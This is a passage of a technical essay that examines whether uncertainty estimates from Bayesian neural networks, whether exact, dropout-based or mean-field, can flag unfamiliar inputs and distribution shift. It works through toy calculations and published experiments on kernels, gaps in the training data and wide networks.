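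*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) suggests that one reason is that tabular datasets often lack variables that matter. When an unrecorded variable changes, the same recorded inputs can lead to a different outcome. Apparent concept shift may therefore be covariate shift in an unmeasured variable. The pandemic fits this description. No ordinary nowcasting model had deaths from a virus among its inputs. That input alone would have made the spring of 2020 unfamiliar, but few people would have thought of including it in 2019.

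### Would retraining help?

Defenders of the alarm can reply that economists refit the weights as new figures arrive, and that data contradicting the old relation ought to make the network less certain.

In the simplest case, contradictory observations do not widen the spread. Suppose the single-weight model receives a hundred more observations from after the break, so that half the outcomes at x = 1 scatter around 2 and half around −1. The prediction moves to 0.5. If the noise variance stays at its assumed value of 1, the spread falls from 0.1 to 0.07, so the model becomes more certain even though the outcomes conflict. This happens because the width of the posterior in a linear model with known noise depends on how many observations there are and where their inputs lie, but not on the outcomes.

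If the model also estimates the noise from the data, the noise variance rises from 1 to 3.25, because each group now lies 1.5 away from the prediction. The spread becomes 0.13, hardly more than before the break, because nearly all of the contradiction goes into the noise term as aleatoric uncertainty. An interval that includes the noise would widen considerably, which is useful, but an alarm on the spread would barely respond. Monte Carlo dropout could do worse, because its spread in the toy model of Osband and colleagues is proportional to the size of the prediction. A prediction that moves from 2 to 0.5 would cut the spread to a quarter of its earlier value.

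Deep networks are not linear, and their spread can depend on the outcomes in more complicated ways. One can also refit on recent data only. With 20 observations from after the break, the spread in the example would be 0.22, more than twice the original value. It would be just as large without the break, though, because the increase comes from using less data.

Retraining also has to wait for outcomes. Sanderink notes that after a model is refitted, the theorem still applies to each fitted version separately, so between refits the spread can detect no more than it could before. Once the outcomes are available, comparing them with the predictions is a more direct use of them than retraining. In Sanderink's data, a monitor that tracked the realised accuracy of the rankings reached an AUROC of 0.796, compared with 0.55 for the pooled uncertainty estimates.

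*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* warns that a model's errors are only loosely linked to real drift and are generally a poor basis for detecting it. This matters to someone who wants to know whether the world has changed, but Rossi's advice is more relevant to someone deciding whether to trust the forecasts. Rossi recommends evaluating the forecasts themselves, using methods that allow their quality to vary over time, rather than testing the parameters for breaks. Either way, the warning arrives late, and in many applications outcomes are also expensive to collect. Retraining is good practice for other reasons, but it does not justify premise 1.

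### Breaks that also move the inputs

Pure concept shift, in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changes but the inputs do not, is probably rare. For example, whatever changes the relation between unemployment and output will probably change unemployment too. *Time to Retrain?* (2024) describes methods that look for drift without outcomes as assuming that the inputs and the relation often change together, and adds that they cannot detect a change in the relation when the inputs stay the same. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) likewise includes mixed shifts, in which both change, among those detectable from inputs alone.

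A quarter can be unfamiliar to a network even if every input series is within its normal range, because the network receives all its inputs together and their combination may be unusual. In June 2020, American consumption of durable goods was 9.4% above its February level, while spending on services was still deeply depressed. In earlier recessions, services had held up better than durable goods.

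The strength of this reply depends on how far the inputs move. In Sanderink's theorem, a break that shifts the input distribution by δ = 0.2 limits balanced accuracy to at most 0.6, however good the score. The relation can reverse completely even when the inputs move only slightly, and the spread cannot reflect the size of that reversal.

Inputs can also change while their relation to the outcome stays the same. An alarm that responded to unfamiliar inputs would have sounded in late 2008, when, by Stock and Watson's account, the old relations largely held. Sanderink tested a rule that stopped trading whenever expected market volatility was unusually high, and it raised false alarms in three periods when trading was profitable. Some false alarms are acceptable where errors have serious consequences, as in a nuclear plant. But they mean that a wide spread is evidence of unfamiliar inputs, and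 only indirectly evidence that the model has stopped working.

Premise 1 is therefore false as a general claim, and it is more doubtful for economic and clinical records than for photographs of airplanes. It does hold for new classes, whose members are unfamiliar inputs, and for upheavals as large as that of 2020. In those cases, whether the method raises an alarm depends on how the posterior behaves where there were no data.

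## Whether exact Bayesian inference is uncertain about unfamiliar inputs

The usual argument for premise 2 is that many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well, and the exact posterior gives all of them some probability. Nothing in the data makes their predictions agree on unfamiliar inputs, so the predictions should differ there.

The last step is doubtful. A lack of data removes one reason for the predictions to agree, but there may be others. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) gives the example of a model that contains only two functions, g and h, which differ at every input. If the data come from g, a few observations rule out h, and the posterior puts all its probability on g. No disagreement then remains, even on unfamiliar inputs. A neural network can represent far more than two functions, but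 the example shows that disagreement comes from the variety of functions that the prior allows and the data do not rule out, rather than from Bayesian inference as such.

*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) gives the less artificial example of a linear classifier, which cannot be very uncertain far from its decision boundary, however far the input is from the training data. Suppose the classifier computes a score w × x and turns it into a probability with the logistic function, and the posterior for w has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1. At x = 1, weights of 1.9 and 2.1 give probabilities of 0.87 and 0.89. At x = 10, the scores are ten times as far apart, but both probabilities exceed 0.9999999, so the predictions differ less for the more unfamiliar input.

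### How the prior determines the spread

To find out what the exact posterior of a neural network does, D'Angelo and Henning first studied infinitely wide networks. Such a network is a Gaussian process, and for numerical outcomes with normal noise there is an exact formula for the posterior of a Gaussian process, so no approximation can be to blame for the result. The architecture and the prior over the weights together fix the covariance function, also called the kernel, k(x, x′). The variance of the predictions at a new input x\* is

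variance(x\*) = k(x\*, x\*) − sum over training inputs xᵢ of βᵢ(x\*) × k(x\*, xᵢ)

The first term is the prior variance. The second is the reduction due to the training data, and its coefficients βᵢ depend on the inputs but not on the outcomes.

Premise 2 holds for one popular kernel, the radial basis function (RBF), which equals exp(−d²/(2l²)) for two inputs at distance d. The length-scale l sets how quickly the function can change. The kernel is 1 at distance zero, so the first term of the variance is the same everywhere. The second term is large only near training inputs, because the kernel falls rapidly with distance. The variance is therefore roughly a constant minus the density of the training data, so it is higher for unfamiliar inputs, as an alarm requires. With l = 1, a noise variance of 0.02 and a single observation, the standard deviation is 0.14 at the observed input, 0.80 one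 unit away and 1.00 three units away.

The kernel of a network with ReLU neurons has neither property. Its prior variance depends on the input, and D'Angelo and Henning found that the kernel's values do not track the distance between inputs. With two input variables, one hidden layer and the prior variances they used, their formula gives a prior variance of 1.5 + r²/4, where r is the distance from the origin.

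Suppose the training data consist of two observations, at (2, 2) and (−2, −2). The points (0, 0) and (4, 4) are equally far from the nearest observation, and under the RBF kernel the spread is 1.00 at both. Under the ReLU kernel it is 0.60 at (0, 0) and 0.86 at (4, 4). The function's value at the origin has a prior correlation of 0.72 with its value at each observed input under the ReLU kernel, compared with 0.02 under the RBF kernel. With the ReLU kernel, the two observations therefore give much information about the function in the gap between them, even though there are no data there.

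Few users choose such a kernel on purpose. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) notes that researchers often set the prior over functions only implicitly, through the architecture and a prior over the weights. They usually choose both for accuracy on familiar data, so if the spread follows the training inputs, it does so by chance.

### Tests on toy data and digits

D'Angelo and Henning drew 20 training points from two round clusters in the plane and compared several architectures. All fitted the data well, but their spreads differed greatly away from the clusters. A harder test used 50 training points in two concentric rings. An alarm should respond in the centre and between the rings, where there are no data. The spread stayed low in both places with ReLU networks and was high only with the RBF kernel and a network built from RBF units.

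Real networks have finite width, and their exact posterior has no formula, so researchers usually approximate it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. This method samples the network's weights by simulating a ball that rolls over a landscape where more probable weights lie lower. It gives the ball random pushes and records its position at intervals. With enough samples, it can approximate the exact posterior as closely as needed, so *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* uses it as a "gold standard" for judging methods that need less computation. D'Angelo and Henning ran it on small networks and found much the same patterns as at infinite width. The defect is therefore not limited to infinitely wide networks, at least in two dimensions.

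They also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to fit one network under two priors, only one of which scaled the variance of the weights to the width of the layer. Both versions fitted the data well, but the spread of their predictions away from the data differed greatly. A user could not have used cross-validation to decide which spread to believe.

One remedy is to choose the architecture for its kernel. Networks with cosine neurons have a kernel close to the RBF kernel, and their spread followed the data well on two-dimensional data. But the advantage disappeared on images. D'Angelo and Henning trained on 1,000 MNIST images of two digits, such as 0 and 1, and tested whether the spread could pick out the other eight digits and pictures of clothing. The infinitely wide ReLU network reached an AUROC of 0.884 on the other digits and 0.995 on the clothing, compared with 0.892 and 0.979 for an RBF kernel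 with a length-scale of 5. They attribute this to the distance between pixel values being a poor measure of how alike two images are. Some unfamiliar images were closer to the training images than some familiar test images were, so no length-scale could separate the two groups.

These scores are better than the theory might suggest. The kernel that failed on two-dimensional inputs reached an AUROC of 0.995, which is almost perfect. But the averages don't show some strange individual results. One familiar digit had a much larger spread than one of the clothing images, and the inputs with the smallest spread of all barely looked like digits.

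D'Angelo and Henning argue that no collection of test sets can cover unfamiliar inputs, since these include everything except the familiar ones. They propose generating inputs on which the spread is small and checking whether these resemble the training data. The ReLU network would fail that check despite its high AUROC.

A second remedy is to specify the desired functions directly and look for a prior over the weights that produces them. According to D'Angelo and Henning, all existing methods enforce the specification on a chosen set of inputs, and it may not hold outside that set. This is awkward for an alarm, because the user would have to list the unfamiliar inputs in advance.

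### The trade-off with generalisation

A prior that improves predictions can also make the model's uncertainty worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs. D'Angelo and Henning sampled 35 noisy points from a sine curve over about two periods and fitted them with an RBF kernel and with a kernel that allows only periodic functions. The periodic kernel had a lower mean squared error on held-out points (0.014 compared with 0.029) and made the training data more probable. But while the RBF kernel's spread widened as soon as the data ended, the periodic kernel's spread stayed narrow far outside the range of the data, because knowing a periodic function over one period determines it everywhere.

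If the curve really is periodic, the predictions outside the range are accurate and the narrow spread is correct. But data from inside the range cannot confirm that the pattern continues outside it. An economist who builds a fixed seasonal pattern into a nowcasting model will probably get better nowcasts in ordinary years, but a misleadingly narrow spread in the first year that breaks the pattern. D'Angelo and Henning claim only that this conflict can occur, and a single example on a sine curve does not establish how common it is.

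The best evidence on the other side comes from a much larger network. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021) describes using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to train a ResNet-20, a 20-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 photographs. The resulting posterior detected house numbers and photographs of unfamiliar classes better than deep ensembles, which are groups of networks trained separately from different random starts. So near-exact inference can work well for detection on realistic images. However, the detection score was the confidence of the averaged prediction, not the disagreement among the sampled networks.

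The average of the sampled networks' predictions can be uncertain because the networks disagree or because each treats the image as ambiguous. If one network gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 for two classes and another gives 0.1 and 0.9, the average is 0.5 for each class. The average is the same if both networks give 0.5 and 0.5, but then they don't disagree. Mutual information distinguishes the two cases. It is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions, where entropy measures how evenly the probability is divided. It is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits in the first case and zero in the second. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, argue that only a measure of disagreement avoids mistaking ambiguous inputs for unfamiliar ones.

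### Weights that the data leave free

The exact posterior certainly behaves differently from ordinary training on one kind of unfamiliar input. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) begins with the corner pixels of MNIST digits, which are black in every training image and so have the value zero. A weight that multiplies one of these pixels has no effect on the network's output for any training image, so the likelihood does not depend on it. If the prior treats that weight as independent of the others, its posterior is exactly its prior. The paper proves this as a lemma for any number of training images.

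When a corner pixel is no longer black, each sampled network multiplies it by random weights drawn from the prior. If noise sets 300 such pixels to 1 and the prior standard deviation is 0.1, as in the MNIST experiments, the input to each first-layer neuron changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1 × √300, or about 1.7. Ordinary training with weight decay avoids this problem because it finds the single most probable setting of the weights. That setting is zero for any weight that only the prior affects, so the network ignores the pixel.

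The result extends to any linear dependence among the inputs. Suppose two indicators, x₁ and x₂, were always equal in the training data. The network's first layer computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals (w₁ + w₂)x₁ on that data, so the data constrain the sum of the two weights but not their difference. When the indicators differ in a later quarter, the unconstrained difference between the weights adds a random amount to each sampled prediction.

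To test the theory, Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to sample networks fitted to MNIST. Along directions in which the training images hardly varied, the weights were distributed almost exactly as in the prior. Adding noise to images along those directions greatly reduced the accuracy of the Bayesian average but not that of the ordinary network.

The loss of accuracy can be severe. On clean CIFAR-10 photographs, the averaged prediction of a ResNet-20 was five percentage points more accurate than ordinary training, but on heavily pixelated ones it was right 44% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary training. Some priors gave even worse results. Under fog or a change of brightness, one Bayesian network on MNIST was no better than guessing, while a deep ensemble stayed above 90% accuracy.

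These results concern accuracy, but an alarm depends on disagreement between sampled networks. Izmailov and colleagues also prove that, in a ReLU classifier with a bounded prior, if an input that was always zero in training becomes large enough, the class that a sampled network assigns generally depends on its random weights and no longer on the rest of the image. Different samples have different random weights, so they will often assign different classes. The random weights that ruin the average prediction could therefore also set off the alarm. Premise 2 thus has a real basis for inputs that break a linear dependence, and more training data of the same kind do not weaken it.

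Izmailov and colleagues would not regard this as a success. They argue that a good method should not be very uncertain about an image that is only slightly unusual and still clearly recognisable, as many of the pixelated photographs are. Izmailov and colleagues also did not test how well disagreement separates corrupted images from clean ones, so the benefit to an alarm is inferred, not measured.

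Whether exact Bayesian inference is uncertain also depends on how the input is unfamiliar. Random noise breaks almost every linear dependence, but moving a digit sideways preserves the relations within small patches of the image. A convolutional network, which processes an image patch by patch, stayed accurate on moved digits. A photograph of an airplane probably has much the same relations between neighbouring pixels as a photograph of a cat. If so, the free weights would add little disagreement about the airplane, even when the classifier has no correct label for it.

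Izmailov and colleagues propose a prior that assigns little variance to the weights in directions where the training inputs did not vary. This prior restored much of the accuracy lost on corrupted inputs. By the same reasoning, it would also remove most of the disagreement among sampled networks, so the user has to choose between accuracy on corrupted inputs and the ability to detect them.

### Why the cruder methods mostly escape

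According to Izmailov and colleagues, Monte Carlo dropout avoids most of the damage because it trains a single network in almost the ordinary way. Weight decay drives the free weights towards zero, and randomly switching off neurons does not make them larger. Deep ensembles avoid it for a similar reason, since each member is an ordinary network.

Bayes by Backprop only partly avoids this problem. In the example with two equal indicators, if each weight has a prior standard deviation of 1 and the data constrain their sum with h = 99, in the notation of the earlier formula, the exact posterior leaves the difference between the weights with its prior standard deviation of 1.41. The mean-field approximation has to treat the weights as independent. Since changing either one alone would worsen the fit, it gives each a standard deviation of 0.1, which leaves their difference with a standard deviation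 of only 0.14. But for a weight on an input that is always zero, the approximation can represent the posterior exactly, so it keeps the prior's standard deviation.

In tests on MNIST, mean-field inference classified 62.5% of noisy digits correctly, compared with 43.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 70.6% for ordinary training. When the brightness changed, it did better than both, with 68.9% correct compared with 22.3% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 50.6% for ordinary training, so the theory does not fully explain its behaviour.

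This robustness can make an alarm miss a relevant change. Suppose a nowcasting network has an input for the share of businesses closed by government order, which was zero in every quarter before 2020. With the exact posterior or Bayes by Backprop, the weights on that input would keep their prior distribution, so the spread of the predictions would rise when the first closures came. With Monte Carlo dropout and weight decay, those weights would be close to zero, so the closures would barely change the nowcast or its spread.

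### What a classifier's uncertainty measures

Li and colleagues object to premise 2 on more general grounds. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of the known labels fits an input, not whether the input comes from a different distribution, and training doesn't require the classifier to learn the features that would reveal such a difference. In one of their tests, a small network trained to tell cars from trucks labeled pictures of dogs "truck" with the same confidence as real trucks, so no threshold on that confidence could have separated the dogs from the trucks.

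A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar images, because some are ambiguous. Many photographs in ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes at once. When Li and colleagues used scores based on the classifier's uncertainty to tell these from photographs of new classes, the AUROC was only about 0.6. They also tested 14 image models on three unfamiliar datasets. With a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the models accepted 66.5% of the unfamiliar ones on average.

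Measuring the network's internal features instead of its output does not solve the problem. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on dogs. Its features for dogs and cats overlapped almost completely, and a score based on distance from the training features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely above guessing. To find the limit for any score of this kind, they trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images, although a real alarm would have no unfamiliar examples to train on. The classifier's AUROC rose slowly with model size and stayed below 0.95 on the hardest dataset, even with the largest model, which was pre-trained on images from across the internet.

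These figures all concern confidence or distance rather than disagreement among sampled networks. An alarm based on how much the sampled networks' predictions differ could in principle avoid the problem with ambiguous images, because the samples can agree that an image is ambiguous. But if the network computes the same features for dogs and cats, each sampled last layer will make the same prediction for both.

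Li and colleagues also argue that epistemic uncertainty, the disagreement among plausible settings of the weights, cannot measure unfamiliarity and becomes less useful as more data arrive. It falls as familiar data accumulate, and with unlimited data the posterior would shrink to a single setting of the weights. No disagreement would then remain on any input, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

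They fitted a Bayesian last layer for three classes (airplanes, dogs and trucks) to features from a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, and approximated the layer's posterior with a normal distribution. As the training set grew, the posterior contracted and detection of unfamiliar inputs worsened until it was close to an ordinary network's.

The argument does not always extend from a last layer to a full network. A last layer has few weights, and enough familiar data will constrain almost all of them. A full network may have weights that familiar data never constrain, and a lemma by Izmailov and colleagues shows that these weights keep their prior distribution however large the training set is. D'Angelo and Henning also note that disagreement outside the range of the data may persist even with infinite data. The posterior collapses everywhere only if the familiar data determine the whole function,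 as in their example with g and h.

A smaller spread does not always make a worse alarm, either. In the single-weight model of the previous section, a hundred observations at x = 1 gave a spread of 0.1 there and 0.2 at x = 2. With ten thousand observations, the spreads would be 0.01 and 0.02, but their order, and therefore the AUROC, would be the same. The shrinkage does harm if the score also includes aleatoric uncertainty, because the noise then hides the much smaller difference. The figure Li and colleagues use to show the effect plots the confidence of the averaged prediction, which also reflects aleatoric uncertainty.

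### Small training sets

If epistemic uncertainty fades as data accumulate, it should be most useful when data are scarce. Raina and Schmah (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, tested this with Bayes by Backprop. They trained networks on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 MNIST digits and sampled 500 networks from each posterior. The unfamiliar images were clothing, Japanese characters, handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, and letters in printed fonts. A second experiment used 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and a network pretrained on ImageNet, with house numbers, new classes, scenes and textures as the unfamiliar images. The table gives the average AUROC over the four unfamiliar datasets in each case.

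| Training images | Disagreement (mutual information) | Entropy of the averaged prediction | Entropy of an ordinary network's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 MNIST | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.47 |
| 1,000 MNIST | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 5,000 MNIST | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 |
| 5,000 CIFAR-10 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

On MNIST, both Bayesian scores detected unfamiliar inputs far better than the entropy of an ordinary network. With 500 training images, part of the gap arose because the ordinary network was a weak baseline. It classified less accurately (84% compared with 93%), and its entropy did worse than guessing at detecting unfamiliar inputs. With 5,000 training images, the two networks were almost equally accurate, but the Bayesian advantage was still large.

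Disagreement also became better at detecting unfamiliar images as the training set grew, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. Both results can hold if more data reduce disagreement on familiar and unfamiliar images at different rates. With 500 digits, the sampled networks probably still disagree about many familiar ones. Adding examples reduces that disagreement first, which widens the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. Disagreement on unfamiliar images would disappear only later, if there were enough data to constrain the whole function, and 5,000 digits are evidently too few.

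Disagreement alone was unreliable on CIFAR-10. Its average AUROC was 0.69, far below the 0.90 of an ordinary network, and on pictures of textures it was only 0.56, while the entropy of the averaged prediction reached 0.97. Raina and Schmah attribute this to the prior, which was a single normal distribution for each weight instead of the mixture they used for MNIST. This would fit D'Angelo and Henning's argument, but the two experiments also differed in architecture, images and pre-training, so the prior may not be the cause. The best scores in both experiments came from averaging the networks' raw outputs before the softmax, so the Bayesian advantage owes at least as much to better average predictions as to disagreement.

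These experiments also do not test the exact posterior. Raina and Schmah used a mean-field approximation and, on MNIST, multiplied the KL term by 0.1, which makes the spread of the constrained weights too narrow. Their good results with digits show that a spread can detect unfamiliar images, but they do not show that it does so because the posterior behaves as premise 2 requires.

Premise 2 is false as a general claim. It holds when the prior lets the function vary freely away from the data, as the RBF kernel does in low dimensions, and it has support when an input breaks a linear relation that held throughout training. For the usual ReLU networks, it has to be tested for each kind of input, and a user who wants to rely on it should choose the prior as carefully as the architecture.

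## Whether the two approximations keep that uncertainty

Monte Carlo dropout and Bayes by Backprop may lose the exact posterior's uncertainty about an unfamiliar input. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways this can happen. Each method picks its distribution q from a limited family, and that family may contain no distribution whose predictions vary widely where the exact posterior's do. Training may also settle on a different distribution even when the family contains a suitable one.

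Their results mostly concern gaps, which are regions without training data between regions with plenty. For example, a model of electricity demand trained on summer and winter days has a gap in spring. An alarm should respond there, because the data don't show how the function behaves between the two regions.

### Why one hidden layer of dropout cannot signal a gap

A network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons computes

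f(x) = b + sum over hidden neurons i of wᵢ × relu(aᵢ(x))

Here aᵢ(x) is the weighted sum of the inputs that reaches neuron i, and relu(a) equals a if a is positive and zero otherwise. The wᵢ are the output weights and b is the output bias. Suppose that the first layer is fixed and that the output weights and the bias vary independently of one another. The variance of a sum of independent quantities is the sum of their variances, so

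variance of f(x) = variance of b + sum over i of (variance of wᵢ) × relu(aᵢ(x))²

As x moves along a line, aᵢ(x) changes at a constant rate. Its squared activation is therefore zero on one side of some point and rises like a parabola on the other. This curve is convex, meaning a straight line between any two of its points never passes below it. Adding convex curves gives another convex curve, so the variance at any input between two others is at most the larger of the variances at those two inputs.

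Monte Carlo dropout often doesn't drop any inputs. The first layer is then fixed, and the formula gives the whole variance. If the variance is small at two clusters of training data, it must be small everywhere on the line between them. A better optimiser or a different prior cannot change this, because the proof depends only on the form of q.

The effect appears in a network with two hidden neurons. The neurons compute relu(x) and relu(−x), both output weights are 1, and the dropout rate is 0.1. With the usual rescaling, dropout multiplies each neuron's output by 1/0.9 with probability 0.9 and by zero otherwise. This multiplier has a mean of 1 and a variance of about 0.11. At most one neuron is active for any x, so the prediction has a mean of |x| and a standard deviation of about 0.33 × |x|.

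Suppose the training data lie near x = 2 and x = −2. The spread is 0.67 at the data, zero at x = 0 and 3.3 at x = 10. An alarm based on the spread would flag the input at x = 10, but its AUROC for telling inputs near zero from familiar ones would be 0, which is worse than guessing. This happens because the spread grows with the size of the activations. If the data lay near 10 and −10 instead and the weights were the same, the spread would be 3.3 at the data and 0.67 at x = 2, where there are no data. Splitting each neuron's output among 25 copies would divide every spread by five, but their order would stay the same, and so would the AUROC.

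The approximation lacks correlation between the output weights. For example, suppose three neurons compute relu(x + 2), relu(x) and relu(x − 2), and their output weights vary together as z, −2z and z, where z is a single random number. Their weighted sum is z times a tent-shaped function that is 2 at x = 0 and zero for x ≤ −2 and x ≥ 2. If z has a standard deviation of 1, the spread is 2 in the middle of the gap and zero at the data, as an alarm requires. If the three weights instead vary independently, with the same standard deviations of 1, 2 and 1, the spread at x = 0 is still 2, but at x = 2 it is 5.7 because the contributions no longer cancel.

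Switching off inputs as well makes the variance non-convex, but Foong and colleagues prove that the variance at the origin still cannot exceed the largest variance at any set of points that surround it. For a network with a single input, of any depth, they also prove that if the spread at two points is below ε, the mean predictions there differ by less than about 2ε × √(2 / dropout rate). This is because dropout sometimes removes the input, and the network then gives the same answer at both points. With a dropout rate of 0.1, two predictions that are 9 units apart force a spread of at least 1 at one of the two points, however much data there is at both. That raises the spread on familiar inputs, where it should be low for an alarm to work.

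### The limit on Bayes by Backprop

Bayes by Backprop also draws the first-layer weights at random, which adds a second part to the variance. This part need not be convex, but Foong and colleagues prove a weaker bound for one hidden layer of ReLU neurons. For an input r on the line between two inputs p and q,

variance at r ≤ variance at p + variance at q

The bound holds in two situations. In the first, the line passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than both p and q. In the second, the line runs parallel to the axis of one input variable and crosses the point where that variable is zero, and r is closer to that point than both p and q. Users commonly standardise their inputs to have an average of zero, which puts the origin in the middle of the data.

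If the spread is the same at both ends, the spread between them can be at most √2, or about 1.41, times as large. In the earlier example of an infinitely wide ReLU network with observations at (2, 2) and (−2, −2), the exact posterior has a spread of 0.14 at the observations and 0.60 at the origin. A mean-field approximation with one hidden layer that matched the exact spread at the observations could reach at most 0.20 at the origin, and a dropout approximation could reach at most 0.14.

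Exact inference in a linear regression also produces a convex variance, so convexity is not a fault in itself. Foong and colleagues therefore checked that the exact posterior of a network with one hidden layer behaves differently. Using two clusters of points in the plane, they compared Monte Carlo dropout and the mean-field approximation with two references, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and exact inference at infinite width. The references were almost indistinguishable, and their spread was much larger between the clusters than at them. The two approximations were as confident between the clusters as at the data.

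They also skipped ordinary training and adjusted the weight distributions directly to match a variance curve that peaks in the gap. Neither method could match this curve with one hidden layer of 50 neurons. The dropout variance was almost constant.

In the main rebuttal, *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) accept the proof but argue that the mean-field bound matters little for large problems. The bound limits the variance at an input inside a box around the origin to the sum of the variances at the box's corners. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so the standard deviation inside could be up to 32 times that at a typical corner without violating the bound. They also note that the bound depends on the position of the origin and the orientation of the axes, and that in a classifier it applies to the raw scores but does not limit the variance of the final decision.

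This objection is fair for Bayes by Backprop but doesn't apply to dropout, whose variance is convex along every line however many input variables there are. With many variables, though, few new inputs lie between training inputs in this strict sense, so the theorems are most relevant to problems with few variables, or with many that vary together.

### Why deeper networks may still fail

The limit does not apply to networks with two hidden layers. Foong and colleagues prove that for any continuous mean function and any continuous variance function on a bounded region, some such network can approximate both as closely as desired. This holds for Bayes by Backprop and for dropout that never drops the inputs.

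The construction for Bayes by Backprop needs only two neurons in the second hidden layer. The weights leading to them have almost no randomness, so each neuron computes a nearly fixed function of the input. One computes the desired prediction, shifted so that it is never negative, and has an output weight close to 1. The other computes the desired standard deviation, and its output weight has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so it adds the desired spread without changing the average prediction. For dropout, two identical neurons with output weights of 1 and −1 can also add spread without changing the average. Their contributions cancel unless dropout removes only one of them. At a dropout rate of 0.1 without rescaling, the pair adds a standard deviation of 0.42 times each neuron's activation.

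Such weights exist, but the training objective does little to favour them. The likelihood depends only on predictions at the training inputs, so the spread of predictions in a gap between those inputs does not affect it. For dropout, the cancelling pair would increase the penalty on large weights without improving the fit, so weight decay should shrink it towards zero. The KL term of Bayes by Backprop does favour wide distributions, but it applies to each weight separately and does not depend on where the resulting spread appears.

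Experiments support this suspicion. Foong and colleagues trained networks with one to ten hidden layers, each of 50 neurons, on the two clusters in the plane. They compared each approximation's spread with that of exact infinite-width inference at 300 points along the line through the clusters. Both methods' spread was often about ten times too small between the clusters and somewhat too large at the data. Adding layers did not fix this. A narrower prior made the methods less overconfident between the clusters, but they then overstated the spread at the data even more, especially in deep networks. Results were similar for networks with three hidden layers on randomly placed clusters in five dimensions, where the approximations' spread was sometimes as large at the data as between the clusters.

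To test whether poor optimisation caused these failures, the researchers first fitted networks with two hidden layers directly to a reference mean and variance, with the variance peaking in the gap. They then gradually replaced this target with each method's ordinary training objective and continued for another 100,000 steps. The peak disappeared, so the failures are at least partly due to the training objective.

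### The case for depth

Farquhar and colleagues think the mean-field approximation becomes less restrictive as networks get deeper. Suppose two inputs reach a neuron through weights u₁ and u₂, and the neuron's output passes through a weight v. If we ignore the non-linearity, the inputs' effective weights are v × u₁ and v × u₂. Both contain v, so they are correlated even though u₁, u₂ and v are independent. Farquhar and colleagues prove that in a linear network, three layers of weights are enough to allow a correlation between any two effective weights. They extend part of this result to networks with piecewise-linear activations, though not strictly to ReLU, because it can be zero.

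To find out what the exact posterior looks like, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks with about 1,000 weights that separated two interlocking crescents of points. They then fitted two normal distributions to a single peak of the posterior, one with correlations between weights and one without. Leaving out the correlations made the fit much worse in shallow networks but only slightly worse in deeper ones. On ImageNet, mean-field methods, which leave out these correlations, were about as accurate and as well calibrated as methods that keep some of them. For example, a ResNet-18 reached 67.4% accuracy with a mean-field method and 66.4% with a more elaborate one.

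This is good evidence that the mean-field approximation does not ruin large classifiers, but weaker evidence that it works as an alarm for unfamiliar inputs. An approximation can be close to one peak of the posterior over the weights and still give the wrong spread of predictions in a gap in the training data. The ImageNet comparison also uses familiar images and compares one approximation with another.

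Farquhar and colleagues ran one direct test. They sampled 1,500 points from a sine curve in two separate intervals and trained mean-field networks with 100 neurons per layer. With one hidden layer, the spread did not increase in the gap between the intervals. With three, it increased, but less than under Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. The result comes from a single run, with the factor that balances the prior against the data set to 65 after they had tried values between 0.1 and 100. They claim only that the result proves a deep mean-field network can be uncertain in a gap, and it does. A user with no reference posterior would not know which value to choose.

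The two groups disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Farquhar and colleagues also found that mean-field inference does not do particularly well on fairly small regression problems. They recommend it mainly for large classifiers, whereas a nowcasting model trained on a couple of hundred quarters is a small regression problem.

### When wide networks ignore the data

Widening the network can make the problem worse. In *Wide Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks Ignore the Data*, Coker, Bruinsma and colleagues (2022) study networks with an odd activation function, such as tanh, where flipping the sign of the input flips the sign of the output. They prove that, for numerical outcomes with normal noise, the predictions of the best mean-field approximation return to those of the prior as the layers get wider. This does not happen with the exact posterior.

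The proof has two parts. First, the KL divergence of the best q from the prior stays below a constant that depends on the data but not on the width. Second, a given divergence has less and less effect in a wide network. With one hidden layer of M neurons,

distance of the mean prediction from the prior mean ≤ ⅔ × √((1 + |x|²/D) / M) × KL

where D is the number of input variables and |x| is the length of the input vector. At an input where |x|²/D = 1, a divergence of 10 in a network of 10,000 neurons lets the mean prediction move by at most 0.09. In an experiment with two observations, at −1 and +1, the mean prediction of networks with more than 1,000 neurons stayed within about 0.01 of the prior mean of zero.

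Such a network has a wide spread but is no better as an alarm, because its spread is roughly the prior value on both familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

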